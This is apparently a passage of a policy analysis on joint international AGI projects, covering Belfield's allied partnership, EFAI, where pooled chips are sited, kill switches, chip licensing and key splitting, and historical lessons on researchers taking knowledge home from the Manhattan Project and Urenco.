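*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips together, build a very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and cheap electricity. Belfield compares this to the US-led F-35 fighter programme, which gave partners technology and subcontracts according to how much they paid.

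At first, nobody would have to stop training models elsewhere. If a pilot project went well, the partnership would buy later generations of chips and could then absorb the remaining private and national projects. At that stage, chipmakers might sell their best chips to the partnership first, or eventually only to the partnership, for a specified period. Buying up the chips would bring the partnership close to being an exclusive project without a ban on its rivals.

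The United States would make the decisions. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks any of them would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies would be notified and consulted. They could always withdraw, so the partnership would have to act in ways that most of them could accept.

A departing ally would lose access to the models and probably the money it had invested in a cluster in the United States. It would keep its own laboratories and any chip factories. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to build a project without the United States, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers and electricity from countries such as France, though he considers this very much a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection.

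The United States, by contrast, would keep the cluster if it left, so a partnership like this is easy for the strongest state to join but gives it no new reason to stay. The partnership might even improve its solo option, since allies would have paid for chips on its territory. In the earlier example, a leader that could make 70 alone got 80 of the 100 it produced with a follower. If the follower's contributions raised the leader's solo option to 80, the leader could demand 85, and the follower's share would fall from 20 to 15.

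Belfield combines the partnership with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would refuse to export the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of an international AI agency. Signing it might be a condition of joining the partnership. Better chips replace the newest ones within years or even months, so a state that lost access would fall behind even if it started with a large stockpile. But the agreement would not by itself punish leaving, because an ally that quit the partnership and still met the safeguards could keep buying chips, at least until the partnership became the only customer.

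The agreement would also be hardest to enforce against the allies Belfield counts on to control the supply chain, which are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If one of them left, its former partners would have trouble cutting it off without hurting their own supply.

Belfield argues for an allied project mainly on grounds of legitimacy, safety and peace, and presents access to chips as an incentive to join. He compares it with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

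### Pools that leave members stronger

Governments can also work together on AI without giving up the means to work alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model (2025) would let investors around the world, including foreign governments, buy shares in the companies developing AGI, which would operate under rules set by the host government. An investing state would exchange money for a claim on the profits. It could leave by selling its shares and would still have its chips and researchers. A blueprint from Oxford in November 2025 proposes that "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading AI powers, develop advanced AI together. The joint work would add to what each country could do, and none would need to close down its national work.

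Governments have launched only one of these pools, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, and the laboratory should start work in 2027. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The public contribution is computing time, so the computers can stay where they are, and a government that withdrew could use them for something else.

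Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts the computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. That would keep about 11,400 GPUs, the chips most often used for AI, running all year. If they were H100s working at the speed assumed earlier, a year-long training run using all of them could reach roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a seventh of the amount that would require approval under Forethought's draft treaty. The seven states could therefore run EFAI at full capacity and still comply with a ban as strict as Forethought's.

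The laboratory will be open and non-profit, and will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. A member that left could keep much of what it had gained, because its researchers could take home new skills and published methods would be free for anyone to use. Spain's aircraft industry gained from the Eurofighter in a similar way.

A better solo option does not necessarily make a member leave. Suppose a state expects a benefit of 20 from taking part in a pool and 10 from working alone. After several years of shared research, these might rise to 24 and 18. The state is better off than before and still benefits more from staying than from leaving, but the difference has shrunk from 10 to 6. A smaller disappointment over money or leadership would now be enough to make it leave.

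Openness also creates a free-rider problem like the one in climate treaties. A government that stopped contributing to an open laboratory could still read its papers and use its methods. The laboratory would have to give contributors something outsiders did not get, such as computing time or a say in what it studies. France, Germany and the Commission had been planning a similar non-profit initiative for the start of 2026, and CFG, a think tank, listed "effective resource sharing structures" among the initiative's requirements.

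For now, the seven European states risk little by strengthening one another. Belfield estimated that the computing cluster for a frontier training run in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so a pool of about €1 billion does not bring any of them close to going it alone. But EFAI is looking for new kinds of AI, and if it found one that needed far less compute, going it alone could quickly become more feasible. Every member would have the method, and so would everyone else if the laboratory had published it.

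The designs compare as follows. The last column assumes that a member leaves in order to build frontier AI itself.

| Design | What members hand over | What they may no longer do | Who decides | What a leaver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Support for a single facility; researchers who choose to move there | Train frontier models outside it | No voting rules given; world leaders could order an emergency halt | National chips, older models |
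| Intelsat for AGI | Money; sole control of the project's data centres and models | Train above a threshold without approval | The US on most matters; two-thirds majorities on major ones | National chips; in the US, also the main AI companies |
| IOCCR | Most frontier compute | Do research above a falling threshold outside supervised sites | A strong executive; a large minority of states can halt work | Very little, unless it hosts a site and can keep the chips working |
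| Belfield's allied partnership | Money, chips, researchers, electricity | Nothing at first; later, perhaps buy the best chips independently | The US, after consulting its allies | Allies: national laboratories and chip factories. US: the cluster as well |
| Open global investment | Money | Nothing | The companies, under the host government's rules | Everything, plus the proceeds of its shares |
| Bridge powers' pool | Contributions to joint development | Nothing | The participating countries | National programmes, plus what it has learned |
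| EFAI | Computing time | Nothing | Public and private partners | Its computers, plus what it has learned |

No design takes everything from its members. The IOCCR would take chips but give some back later, while MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI rely mainly on bans, which a departing member would stop obeying. The strongest state would give up less under Intelsat for AGI than under the IOCCR, and much less again under Belfield's partnership. It would presumably find the partnership the most acceptable of the three and the IOCCR the least.

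### A monopoly's power over its members

An exclusive project would have far more capable AI than anyone outside it. Whoever controlled that AI could use it against other countries, other members or their own citizens. Forethought counts the concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with well-regulated private companies.

Pooling makes this danger worse because it weakens members' threat to leave, which is a check on power. In Belfield's partnership, that threat is almost the only check the allies have. A mistreated member that could build AGI alone or with others can leave and compete with the project, but one that has handed over its chips and researchers has to put up with more. The more a design reduces its members' ability to go it alone, the more it needs votes, vetoes or other protections inside the project. Belfield's allies would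 have the right to leave but no votes, while Forethought's founders would have votes, and perhaps a veto on major decisions, but would lose a lot by leaving to race.

One reply to the objection is that power may become concentrated anyway. If the alternative is an AGI project run by the American government alone, sharing control with eight other founders spreads power more widely. Forethought adds that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each government fears being dominated by the others and will insist on safeguards. Belfield makes a similar comparison and also thinks that private companies have too few ways to prevent misuse. These arguments are persuasive if one expects a national monopoly or an unregulated race, but much weaker if several regulated companies could keep competing safely, because an exclusive project would then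 create an avoidable monopoly.

Supermajorities are meant to stop the strongest member from running the project in its own interest, but they work only for the decisions they cover. In Forethought's design, the United States would need other countries' votes to deploy or release a model, and to set the policy on when it is safe to go further. Starting a particular training run is not on the list of major decisions, so an American majority could apparently order one as long as the run complied with that policy. A vote also cannot physically stop a government from seizing a data centre on its own soil, so Forethought adds joint custody.

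A minority veto gives small states more protection. Under the IOCCR plan, if 30% of members were enough to shut down the chips, three states in a group of nine could stop a project that the other six were misusing. But the same three states could threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something else or, worse, switch off the common project just before leaving to start their own. The veto can therefore increase the value of a joint departure, which pooling is supposed to reduce. One answer would be to let a minority halt new training but not everyday use of existing models, so that a breakaway group could do less damage.

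The remaining safeguard is a time limit on Forethought's treaty, which members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought generally wants to avoid making major decisions permanent, and a deadline would let members renegotiate once they knew more about what AGI could do. But if AI systems began improving themselves rapidly, whoever controlled the project might need much less than five years to become too powerful to challenge. A shorter limit would protect better against that, but it would also weaken the effect of pooling. Governments that expected the ban to end in two years would have good reason to keep their research teams together and keep buying chips, so they would be ready to compete when it expired.

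## Pooling compute: where the chips sit and who can switch them off

A government that agrees to pool its compute might hand over chips that are already running, give up its claim to chips that have not been made yet, or keep its chips where they are and let its partners share the power to switch them off. Installed chips are the hardest to hand over because companies own most of them and customers are using them. Future chips are easier to pool because nobody owns them yet, and within a year or so they will provide more computing power than all the chips now running. A shared off switch matters most when the chips are in a country whose government might want to take them.

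### Who has the chips

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 15%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares for March of that year, from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of the world total. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute had ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

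Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. On the customs-based shares, roughly 12 million of those would be in the United States, fewer than 2 million in China and about 3 million everywhere else. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a pool of "bridge powers", counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in known American clusters in October 2025 and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. A project of the United States and its allies would therefore get nearly all its installed chips from the United States, the member best able to go it alone.

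Governments own few of these chips. In the *Trends* dataset, companies' share of capacity rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell to about 15%. The real gap may be wider, because public bodies publish more about their machines than companies do. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

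### Committing chips that companies own

Before a government could commit these chips to a joint project, it would have to get control of them. It could buy them, rent them on long contracts, or requisition them under any emergency powers it has. Buying would be very expensive for a large state, since the world's annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Renting would be the least disruptive, but the owner would get the chips back when the contract ended. All three would displace the customers now using the chips, and the government would have to compensate them or find them other capacity.

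Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, so the government would have to bind the cloud companies as well as the developers. It would also have to decide what to do about the large amount of AI compute that the leading developers don't use. If that compute stayed outside the pool, its owners could rent it to a new national laboratory on the day the government left the joint project.

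A data centre's operator may answer to a government other than the host country's. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over whatever is on its territory, so two governments can have a claim to the same site. If France pledged a data centre that an American company operated, the US government might order the company not to cooperate. Richardson and colleagues caution that control also depends on a government's power to enforce its legal claim, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. Even so, France would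 be wise to get US consent first or find another operator.

Once a government controls the chips, it still has to give up that control. If it only orders its companies to serve the project, it can cancel the order when it leaves and be as able to go it alone as before. To make leaving harder, it has to transfer something it cannot easily take back. For example, it could ship the chips abroad or give other members some of the digital keys that the chips need to run.

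### Chips that factories have yet to make

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at that rate, today's chips will make up 40% of the world's AI compute in a year and 16% in two years. A member that handed over all its chips but kept buying new ones for itself would soon have as much compute as before.

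Members could deal with this by ordering new chips jointly, as in Belfield's allied partnership. No company would then have to surrender anything it already owned. Forethought suggests that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips in the future. That would give Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, more confidence to expand. Governments could also speed up construction by commissioning power stations and waiving planning and environmental rules.

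A joint order would also leave fewer chips for national programmes. Chip production began to limit the growth of AI compute in 2026, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026), and new factories take years to build. While the shortage lasts, any chip the project buys is one that a departing member cannot buy. But Forethought hopes the project will persuade manufacturers to expand. If they expanded enough to supply everybody, a joint order would no longer keep chips from anyone, and the members would need an explicit ban on buying chips outside the joint order.

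### What a host government could seize

A government can send police or soldiers into any data centre on its territory. Suppose a coalition has 100 units of compute, 75 of them American, and commits all of it to the project. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States. Once the chips had moved, the United States could leave with the 50 units it could seize, 25 fewer than it contributed.

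Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If the project tripled to 300 units, the United States could seize 150, twice what it had at the start. If the project grew tenfold, the United States could seize 500. To keep that figure from exceeding 75, members could put no more than a quarter of the tripled project on American soil, or 7.5% of the tenfold one.

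These figures exaggerate the danger if American compute would have grown just as fast without the project. In that case the United States would have had 225 units of its own, more than the 150 it would have after seizing its half of the project. It would also have lost its lead, since its partners would have 150 units too, whereas at the start it had three times as much compute as all of them combined.

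An even balance would offer little protection if building AGI took a fixed amount of compute. Suppose it took 120 units. The United States could not have built AGI with the 75 units it started with, but it could with the 150 it seized. A larger project can therefore make its members more equal while also giving its main host, for the first time, enough compute to build AGI alone. If the host seized the chips after the project had built AGI, as Forethought fears, it would also get the finished system.

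### By share, at one site or spread out

The members could divide up the data centres in other ways. The table shows how much compute would be on each founder's territory if the leader started with 75 of the 100 units, the other eight founders had about 3 each, and the project then tripled in size.

| Where the data centres are | Leader | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before pooling | 75 | 3 |
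| In proportion to what each member brought | 225 | 9 |
| Half with the leader, the rest spread evenly | 150 | 19 |
| All at one neutral site outside the membership | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over all nine | 33 | 33 |

Siting by share is the easiest to agree on because few chips have to move, but it leaves the leader's advantage over the others unchanged. Forethought chose to put half the chips in the United States, partly to make joining more attractive to the Americans and partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in the other likely founding countries. Putting that many chips there makes the entry condition easier to meet but the staying condition harder.

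A neutral site would put the chips out of every member's reach, but the host would have all 300 units on its soil. The members could choose a country with too few AI researchers to use the chips. But a small country might not be able to refuse a powerful member that wanted the site, and few small countries could power it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer will need about 9 gigawatts by 2030 if trends up to early 2025 continue, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Abecassis and colleagues advise their bridge powers to use as little compute as possible in non-member states, because a foreign host could cut off access or tamper with the models.

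Spreading the data centres evenly would cut the compute the leader could seize from 75 units to 33, but it would raise what each of the other members could seize from 3 units to 33. Most of them might not have the researchers to do much with it alone. If four of them left together, however, they would have 133 units, far more than the leader had to begin with. An even spread would therefore make it easier for groups of members to break away, especially neighbours that trust one another.

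A training run can use data centres in several countries, but Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to remain slightly more efficient. They recommend a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. Their plan relies on five planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each, so a host that left and kept its site would take about a fifth of those chips.

### An off switch for every founder

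Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches, wherever the data centres are. In the simplest version, any founder could send a command that shut a data centre down. But a government that had just seized the building could cut its outside connections before the command arrived.

It would be safer if the chips needed permission to keep running. Aarne and Petrie describe an operating licence, a digitally signed message that a chip needs in order to work. If licences expired every few weeks, cutting the connections would not help a host, because the chips would lock when the next licence failed to arrive.

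How well licensing protects against seizure depends on how many founders must sign each licence. If all nine had to sign, a host could not run seized chips, but any founder could stop the whole project over an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as a protection against abuse, that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. Chips would then stop only if all of those states agreed to stop them. But if the host was one of those states, it could seize the chips and license them itself. If six of the nine founders had to sign, a host would need five other founders to run seized chips, and any four founders could shut the project down.

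The switch could also help a state that wanted to leave. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could double its advantage by refusing to sign for anyone else's. If only six of the nine founders' signatures are required, the other eight could carry on without that state.

A mutual veto would affect bargaining even if no state used it. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use it rarely, and think it is valuable because it gives lagging states leverage to make leading states slow down or share technology.

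No AI chip on the market is known to have a switch like this. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches and considers them a bad idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the US Congress was considering for its annual defence legislation in November 2026, is meant to stop smuggling by checking that exported AI chips stay where they are supposed to be. Its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, as CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, points out.

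Location checks may be practical. In one kind, a chip would answer a signal from a known server, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Location checks would do little against seizure, though, because a host can seize chips without moving them. The requirements would also not apply to chips that stay in the United States, the most important host, because the bill's March 2026 text covers only chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security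 Act*, 2026).

### Splitting the model among the founders

Locking the chips does not stop a host from copying the model and running it elsewhere. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the project's models and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Cryptographers have known how to split a key like this since the 1970s. Suppose three founders want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number. They draw a sloping line on a graph so that it crosses the vertical axis at that number, and each founder gets one other point on the line. A founder with a single point learns nothing about the number, because lines through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Two founders who combine their points can draw the line and read off the number. To require six out of nine shares instead, the founders use a curve that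 takes six points to determine, and hand out nine points.

A host that seized a data centre would then have one share of the key and need five more. If it destroyed its share, the other eight founders could still decrypt the model. The project could lose up to three founders this way and still decrypt it. If four left together, neither they nor the five who stayed would have enough shares. The project would have to issue new shares before that happened, or risk losing access to its own model.

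Forethought proposes all this only "if technically feasible". The difficulty is that chips have to decrypt a model to run it. Splitting the key therefore protects stored copies, but a copy running in a data centre that the host has just seized is only as safe as the chips. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model might take only one compromised device, whereas breaking the rules on training would take a great many.

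Splitting keys is a standard technique, but no group of governments uses it to hold a shared frontier model, because no joint AGI project is running.

### Chips that run only under jointly signed rules

The founders could also build the project's rules into the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. The system would work roughly like this:

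1. The major states or blocs agree on a set of rules. For example, a chip might refuse to take part in training above a certain size unless the model has passed safety checks.
2. Each of them signs the rules with its own secret digital key.
3. The security processor checks the signatures and installs the rules only if all of them are valid.
4. The rules expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chip locks unless its owner has installed new ones.
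5. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones, so that no single state can bring everything to a halt.

If a government left the project, the chips on its soil would still operate under the project's rules, which the government could not change alone.

The states could instead let a two-thirds majority set the rules, but Aarne and Petrie expect the major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other states could agree on rules that slowed one state's chips, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Even the power to extend old rules is open to abuse in a small group. With three states, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

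Each state would also need to trust chips that somebody else had made. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the cost of security from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Inspectors would also take random samples from the factory. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one doctored device if there were 1,000, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000.

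Nobody makes chips like this yet. Some of the parts exist, including open-source designs for security processors, but Aarne and Petrie think commercial ones are unlikely to withstand a determined government because they were designed for lower stakes. Older chips would also remain a problem for years. At the speeds assumed earlier, a million H100s working together, only 6% of the world's stock, could carry out 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. That is the limit for unapproved training in Forethought's draft treaty. Members would therefore have to register and pool the old chips as well as put locks on the new ones.

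### A supply chain that no bloc controls

A state that could make advanced chips by itself could gradually leave the project by producing chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make the chips alone. For instance, one might make the manufacturing equipment, another the processors and a third the memory.

Countries already depend on each other for frontier chips, although nobody set this up to hold a coalition together. No country has a complete supply chain. American companies design most of the chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines. China has gone furthest in building an alternative but is still far from having one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to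 foreign memory chips.

The division has to ensure that states that might leave together would still lack something they need. Forethought excludes Taiwan from the founding group to make it easier for China to join. None of the founders could replace TSMC quickly. But if the United States left along with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan kept supplying them, the breakaway group would have almost everything it needed.

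Governments are also trying to depend less on one another for chips. Bringing American chipmaking home would cost more than $500 billion over 20 years, according to a figure cited by Abecassis and colleagues. To keep the supply chain divided, a treaty would have to stop members from building the parts of the chain they lack, which many of them want as insurance against a war over Taiwan. China has a particularly strong reason to refuse, since it is, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in chip supplies as the United States. A departing member could also keep using the chips it already had, so a divided supply chain would only limit how fast it could rebuild.

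### Enforced rules or monitoring

Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips with built-in rules would sustain an agreement as well as monitoring would. Under monitoring, security processors let each state prove what its chips are doing but do not restrict how it uses them. If one state breaks the agreement, the others can use all their chips to compete as soon as they find out. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could pull ahead while its rivals, still bound, negotiated new rules or tried to break the restrictions themselves.

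The tripled project has 150 units of compute in the United States and 150 elsewhere. This example assumes that each side's chance of winning a race equals its share of the compute that is running. If the members rely on monitoring, the United States can seize its half and have a 50% chance of winning. If they rely on locks, it has no chance when the locks hold, but is nearly certain to win when it can break its own locks and the others cannot break theirs. So if the United States thought it had a 20% chance of breaking the locks, locks would seem to deter it much better than monitoring.

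But the United States could find out without leaving. It could try to break the locks in secret, give up if it failed, and leave only if it succeeded, by which time its chance of winning would be close to 100%. In the earlier first example of the stability inequality, an agreement held only if that chance was below 74%. By that standard, the enforced agreement would fail even though the monitored one would hold.

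The difference would be smaller if engineers had to break the locks one chip at a time, because the other members would have time to notice and respond. But Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software flaw that would unlock a very large number of chips at once.

Locks also have an advantage over monitoring when an agreement breaks down. States that rely on monitoring have huge amounts of unrestricted compute, so one violation could set off a sudden and dangerous race. Monitoring would also be too slow if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025, but it would be more plausible for a host that seized a finished AGI and the chips to run it.

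If one member broke away, much would depend on how fast the others could free their own chips. If six signatures out of nine could change the rules, the other eight founders could lift the restrictions the same day, but a US veto could block this. The United States is the founder most likely to demand a veto, and it probably also has the best chance of getting around the locks. The members could give it a veto over new restrictions but let the others lift existing ones after a serious breach. They would then have to agree on what counted as a breach, and a false alarm could free everyone's chips at once.

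## Pooling researchers: why knowledge leaves with people

A government that seized the project's chips would still need people who knew how to train a frontier model on them. Few people have led a training run of that size, because few organisations have carried one out. If a joint project hired most of these people, national programmes would be short of experts. But a researcher who comes home after three years on the project probably knows more than before, while any chips the government gets back are three years older.

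Sending researchers to the project can therefore weaken a member's solo option at first and strengthen it later. The later effect is larger for members that start behind, since their staff have more to learn. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader could make 70 alone and a follower 10, and they split 100 into 80 and 20. If the follower's staff learned enough to raise its solo option to 30, cooperation would produce no gain to share, and the leader would get only the 70 it could make alone. If the follower's option rose to 35, no division would satisfy both. The danger is smaller in a race for a single prize, because a stronger follower also lowers the leader's chance of winning alone.

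### British scientists in the Manhattan Project

In 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. That October President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that their countries coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply, which Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts among his more serious errors in dealing with the United States. By June 1942, when Churchill proposed pooling everything on equal terms, the Americans were ahead and Roosevelt had lost interest.

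Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had opposed leaving the work to the Americans. He warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want to be at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted that neighbour. But Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge worried that its early research was "a dwindling asset".

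In the Quebec Agreement, signed in August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it on anyone else or sharing information about it. Britain also let the United States limit its commercial use of atomic energy after the war. When the two sides exchanged progress reports, the British learned that the Manhattan Project would cost more than $1 billion. Britain spent about £500,000 on its own project in 1943. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist involved, concluded that Britain should abandon its wartime project and send its scientists to America, according to Fakley's *The British Mission* (1983), an outline drawn from the official British history.

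About 35 scientists joined the British team at Berkeley, which worked on separating uranium. Another 19 went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and six of them became group heads there. The Americans placed the British in existing teams but kept them out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

Britain gave up little by sending scientists to the Manhattan Project. Its officials had already studied a wholly independent programme and concluded that it could not affect the war in Europe. The Americans did not depend on the British. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, often praised their contribution but added that the United States could have managed without it.

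### The British bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to keep collaborating after the war, but Roosevelt told no one in his government, and the agreement had no effect after he died. In August 1946 President Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that made passing restricted nuclear data to others punishable by death. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access even to reports they had written, according to Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*. The last of them left in April 1947.

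By then Britain was going it alone. In September 1945 officials had begun planning to produce plutonium, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952.

People who had worked on the wartime project ran much of this programme. William Penney, who had calculated bomb effects at Los Alamos, led the design of the British bomb. Klaus Fuchs headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the main research establishment. Staff from a joint laboratory in Montreal designed one of Britain's first reactors. According to Lee, all the members of the Los Alamos mission took up senior scientific posts when they returned.

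The returning scientists also had a say in which kind of bomb to build. Those who had stayed in Britain favoured uranium, while those who had been in America argued for plutonium because it was a more efficient explosive. Britain chose plutonium, mainly because it was cheaper. The Americans had excluded British scientists from this area, so Britain had to work out the metallurgy for itself.

Fakley, who was a scientific adviser at the British defence ministry, writes that there is "no dispute" that taking part benefited Britain considerably. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed along remarkably similar lines during eleven years apart.

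It is harder to establish how much time the returning scientists saved. Britain tested its bomb almost six years after deciding to build one. It started by copying the design tested in 1945, yet took longer than the original project, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). The paper attributes the delay partly to *tacit knowledge*, meaning skills that people cannot fully write down and have to learn by practice or from someone who has them. Nineteen people could not bring home all the skills of a laboratory that had needed several thousand staff.

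The Soviet Union copied the same bomb in about four years, less time than Britain took with its returning staff. Its physicists used a sketch, measurements and a detailed description that Fuchs, who was also a Soviet spy, handed over in June 1945. This does not mean that documents are worth more than people, because Stalin gave the work top priority while postwar Britain was close to bankrupt. The Soviet physicists also had to develop the practical skills from scratch, despite having the design.

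The United States shut Britain out of the joint project. Any AGI project that expelled a member, or stopped sharing with it, would similarly send trained people home to a government that had just lost its reason not to build AGI on its own.

### What Khan took from Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, used knowledge from a joint project to help his own country, Pakistan, which had never been part of it. The project was Urenco, which Germany, the Netherlands and Britain set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. All three governments had to approve before a citizen of any other country could see the designs.

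Khan went to work for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. He got access to secret documents because of a misunderstanding about his clearance, and a Dutch security officer failed to tell the three governments' joint committee, according to *Part 1* (2021), an account of a British government file on the affair. In late 1974 he spent 16 days translating German centrifuge designs. He took documents home to translate and asked colleagues to photograph drawings.

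The Dutch moved Khan to other work in October 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. From Pakistan, he kept asking former colleagues for information. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left, but took until the mid-1980s to produce enough for a weapon. Urenco's owners were slow to understand what had happened. Their joint committee was still discussing the background to the case in June 1979, according to Hansard (1979).

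The supplier list may have mattered as much as the blueprints, because Pakistan learned from it where to buy what it could not make. Iraq's agents also stole Urenco's technology (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), and Iraq bought key equipment abroad, but it still had not solved the problems of producing bomb material when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

An AI researcher who went home with a project's methods would have more trouble buying equipment than Khan did, because far fewer companies sell the chips, which makes export controls easier to enforce. But a member that already had chips might need only the methods. In the earlier seizure example, building AGI took 120 units of compute and the United States had 75. If its researchers came home with methods that halved the requirement to 60, the United States could build AGI without seizing anything.

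### Compartments, secrecy and non-compete clauses

The MAGIC plan has the most explicit rules for staff. Scientists would work in compartments, each seeing only what their task required, and would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign secrecy agreements, with prison among the penalties, and non-compete clauses to keep them from working on similar AI projects after they left. Forethought's draft treaty sets no terms for staff.

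The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for keeping secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that this can be done, since the US military maintained strict secrecy although about 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. But Soviet intelligence had known about Western research on the bomb since September 1941, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed on the design before the first test.

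Compartmentalization did keep some knowledge from leaving, though. The British came home without the plutonium metallurgy they needed because the Americans had never given them access to it. A joint AGI project could do the same by keeping each member's staff out of some part of the work, such as data preparation or network design.

Dividing the project into compartments would slow the research, because people who cannot see the whole system are worse at working out why a training run is failing. It would also make members less able to check on one another. A government voting on whether to deploy a model would have to take much on trust if its experts had seen only a quarter of the project. The leading state would probably still know the most, since its companies would do much of the development, so compartments would mainly hold back the followers. That might preserve the leader's advantage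 if members went it alone, which helps to satisfy the leader but gives the others a reason to resent the arrangement, as the British did.

Secrecy agreements deter people who expect to keep living where a court can reach them. A Dutch court sentenced Khan to four years in prison in 1983, while he was in Pakistan. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not properly received a summons, and prosecutors gave up because they could not serve him with one. A government that left the joint project to build AGI on its own would be very unlikely to extradite the researchers it needed.

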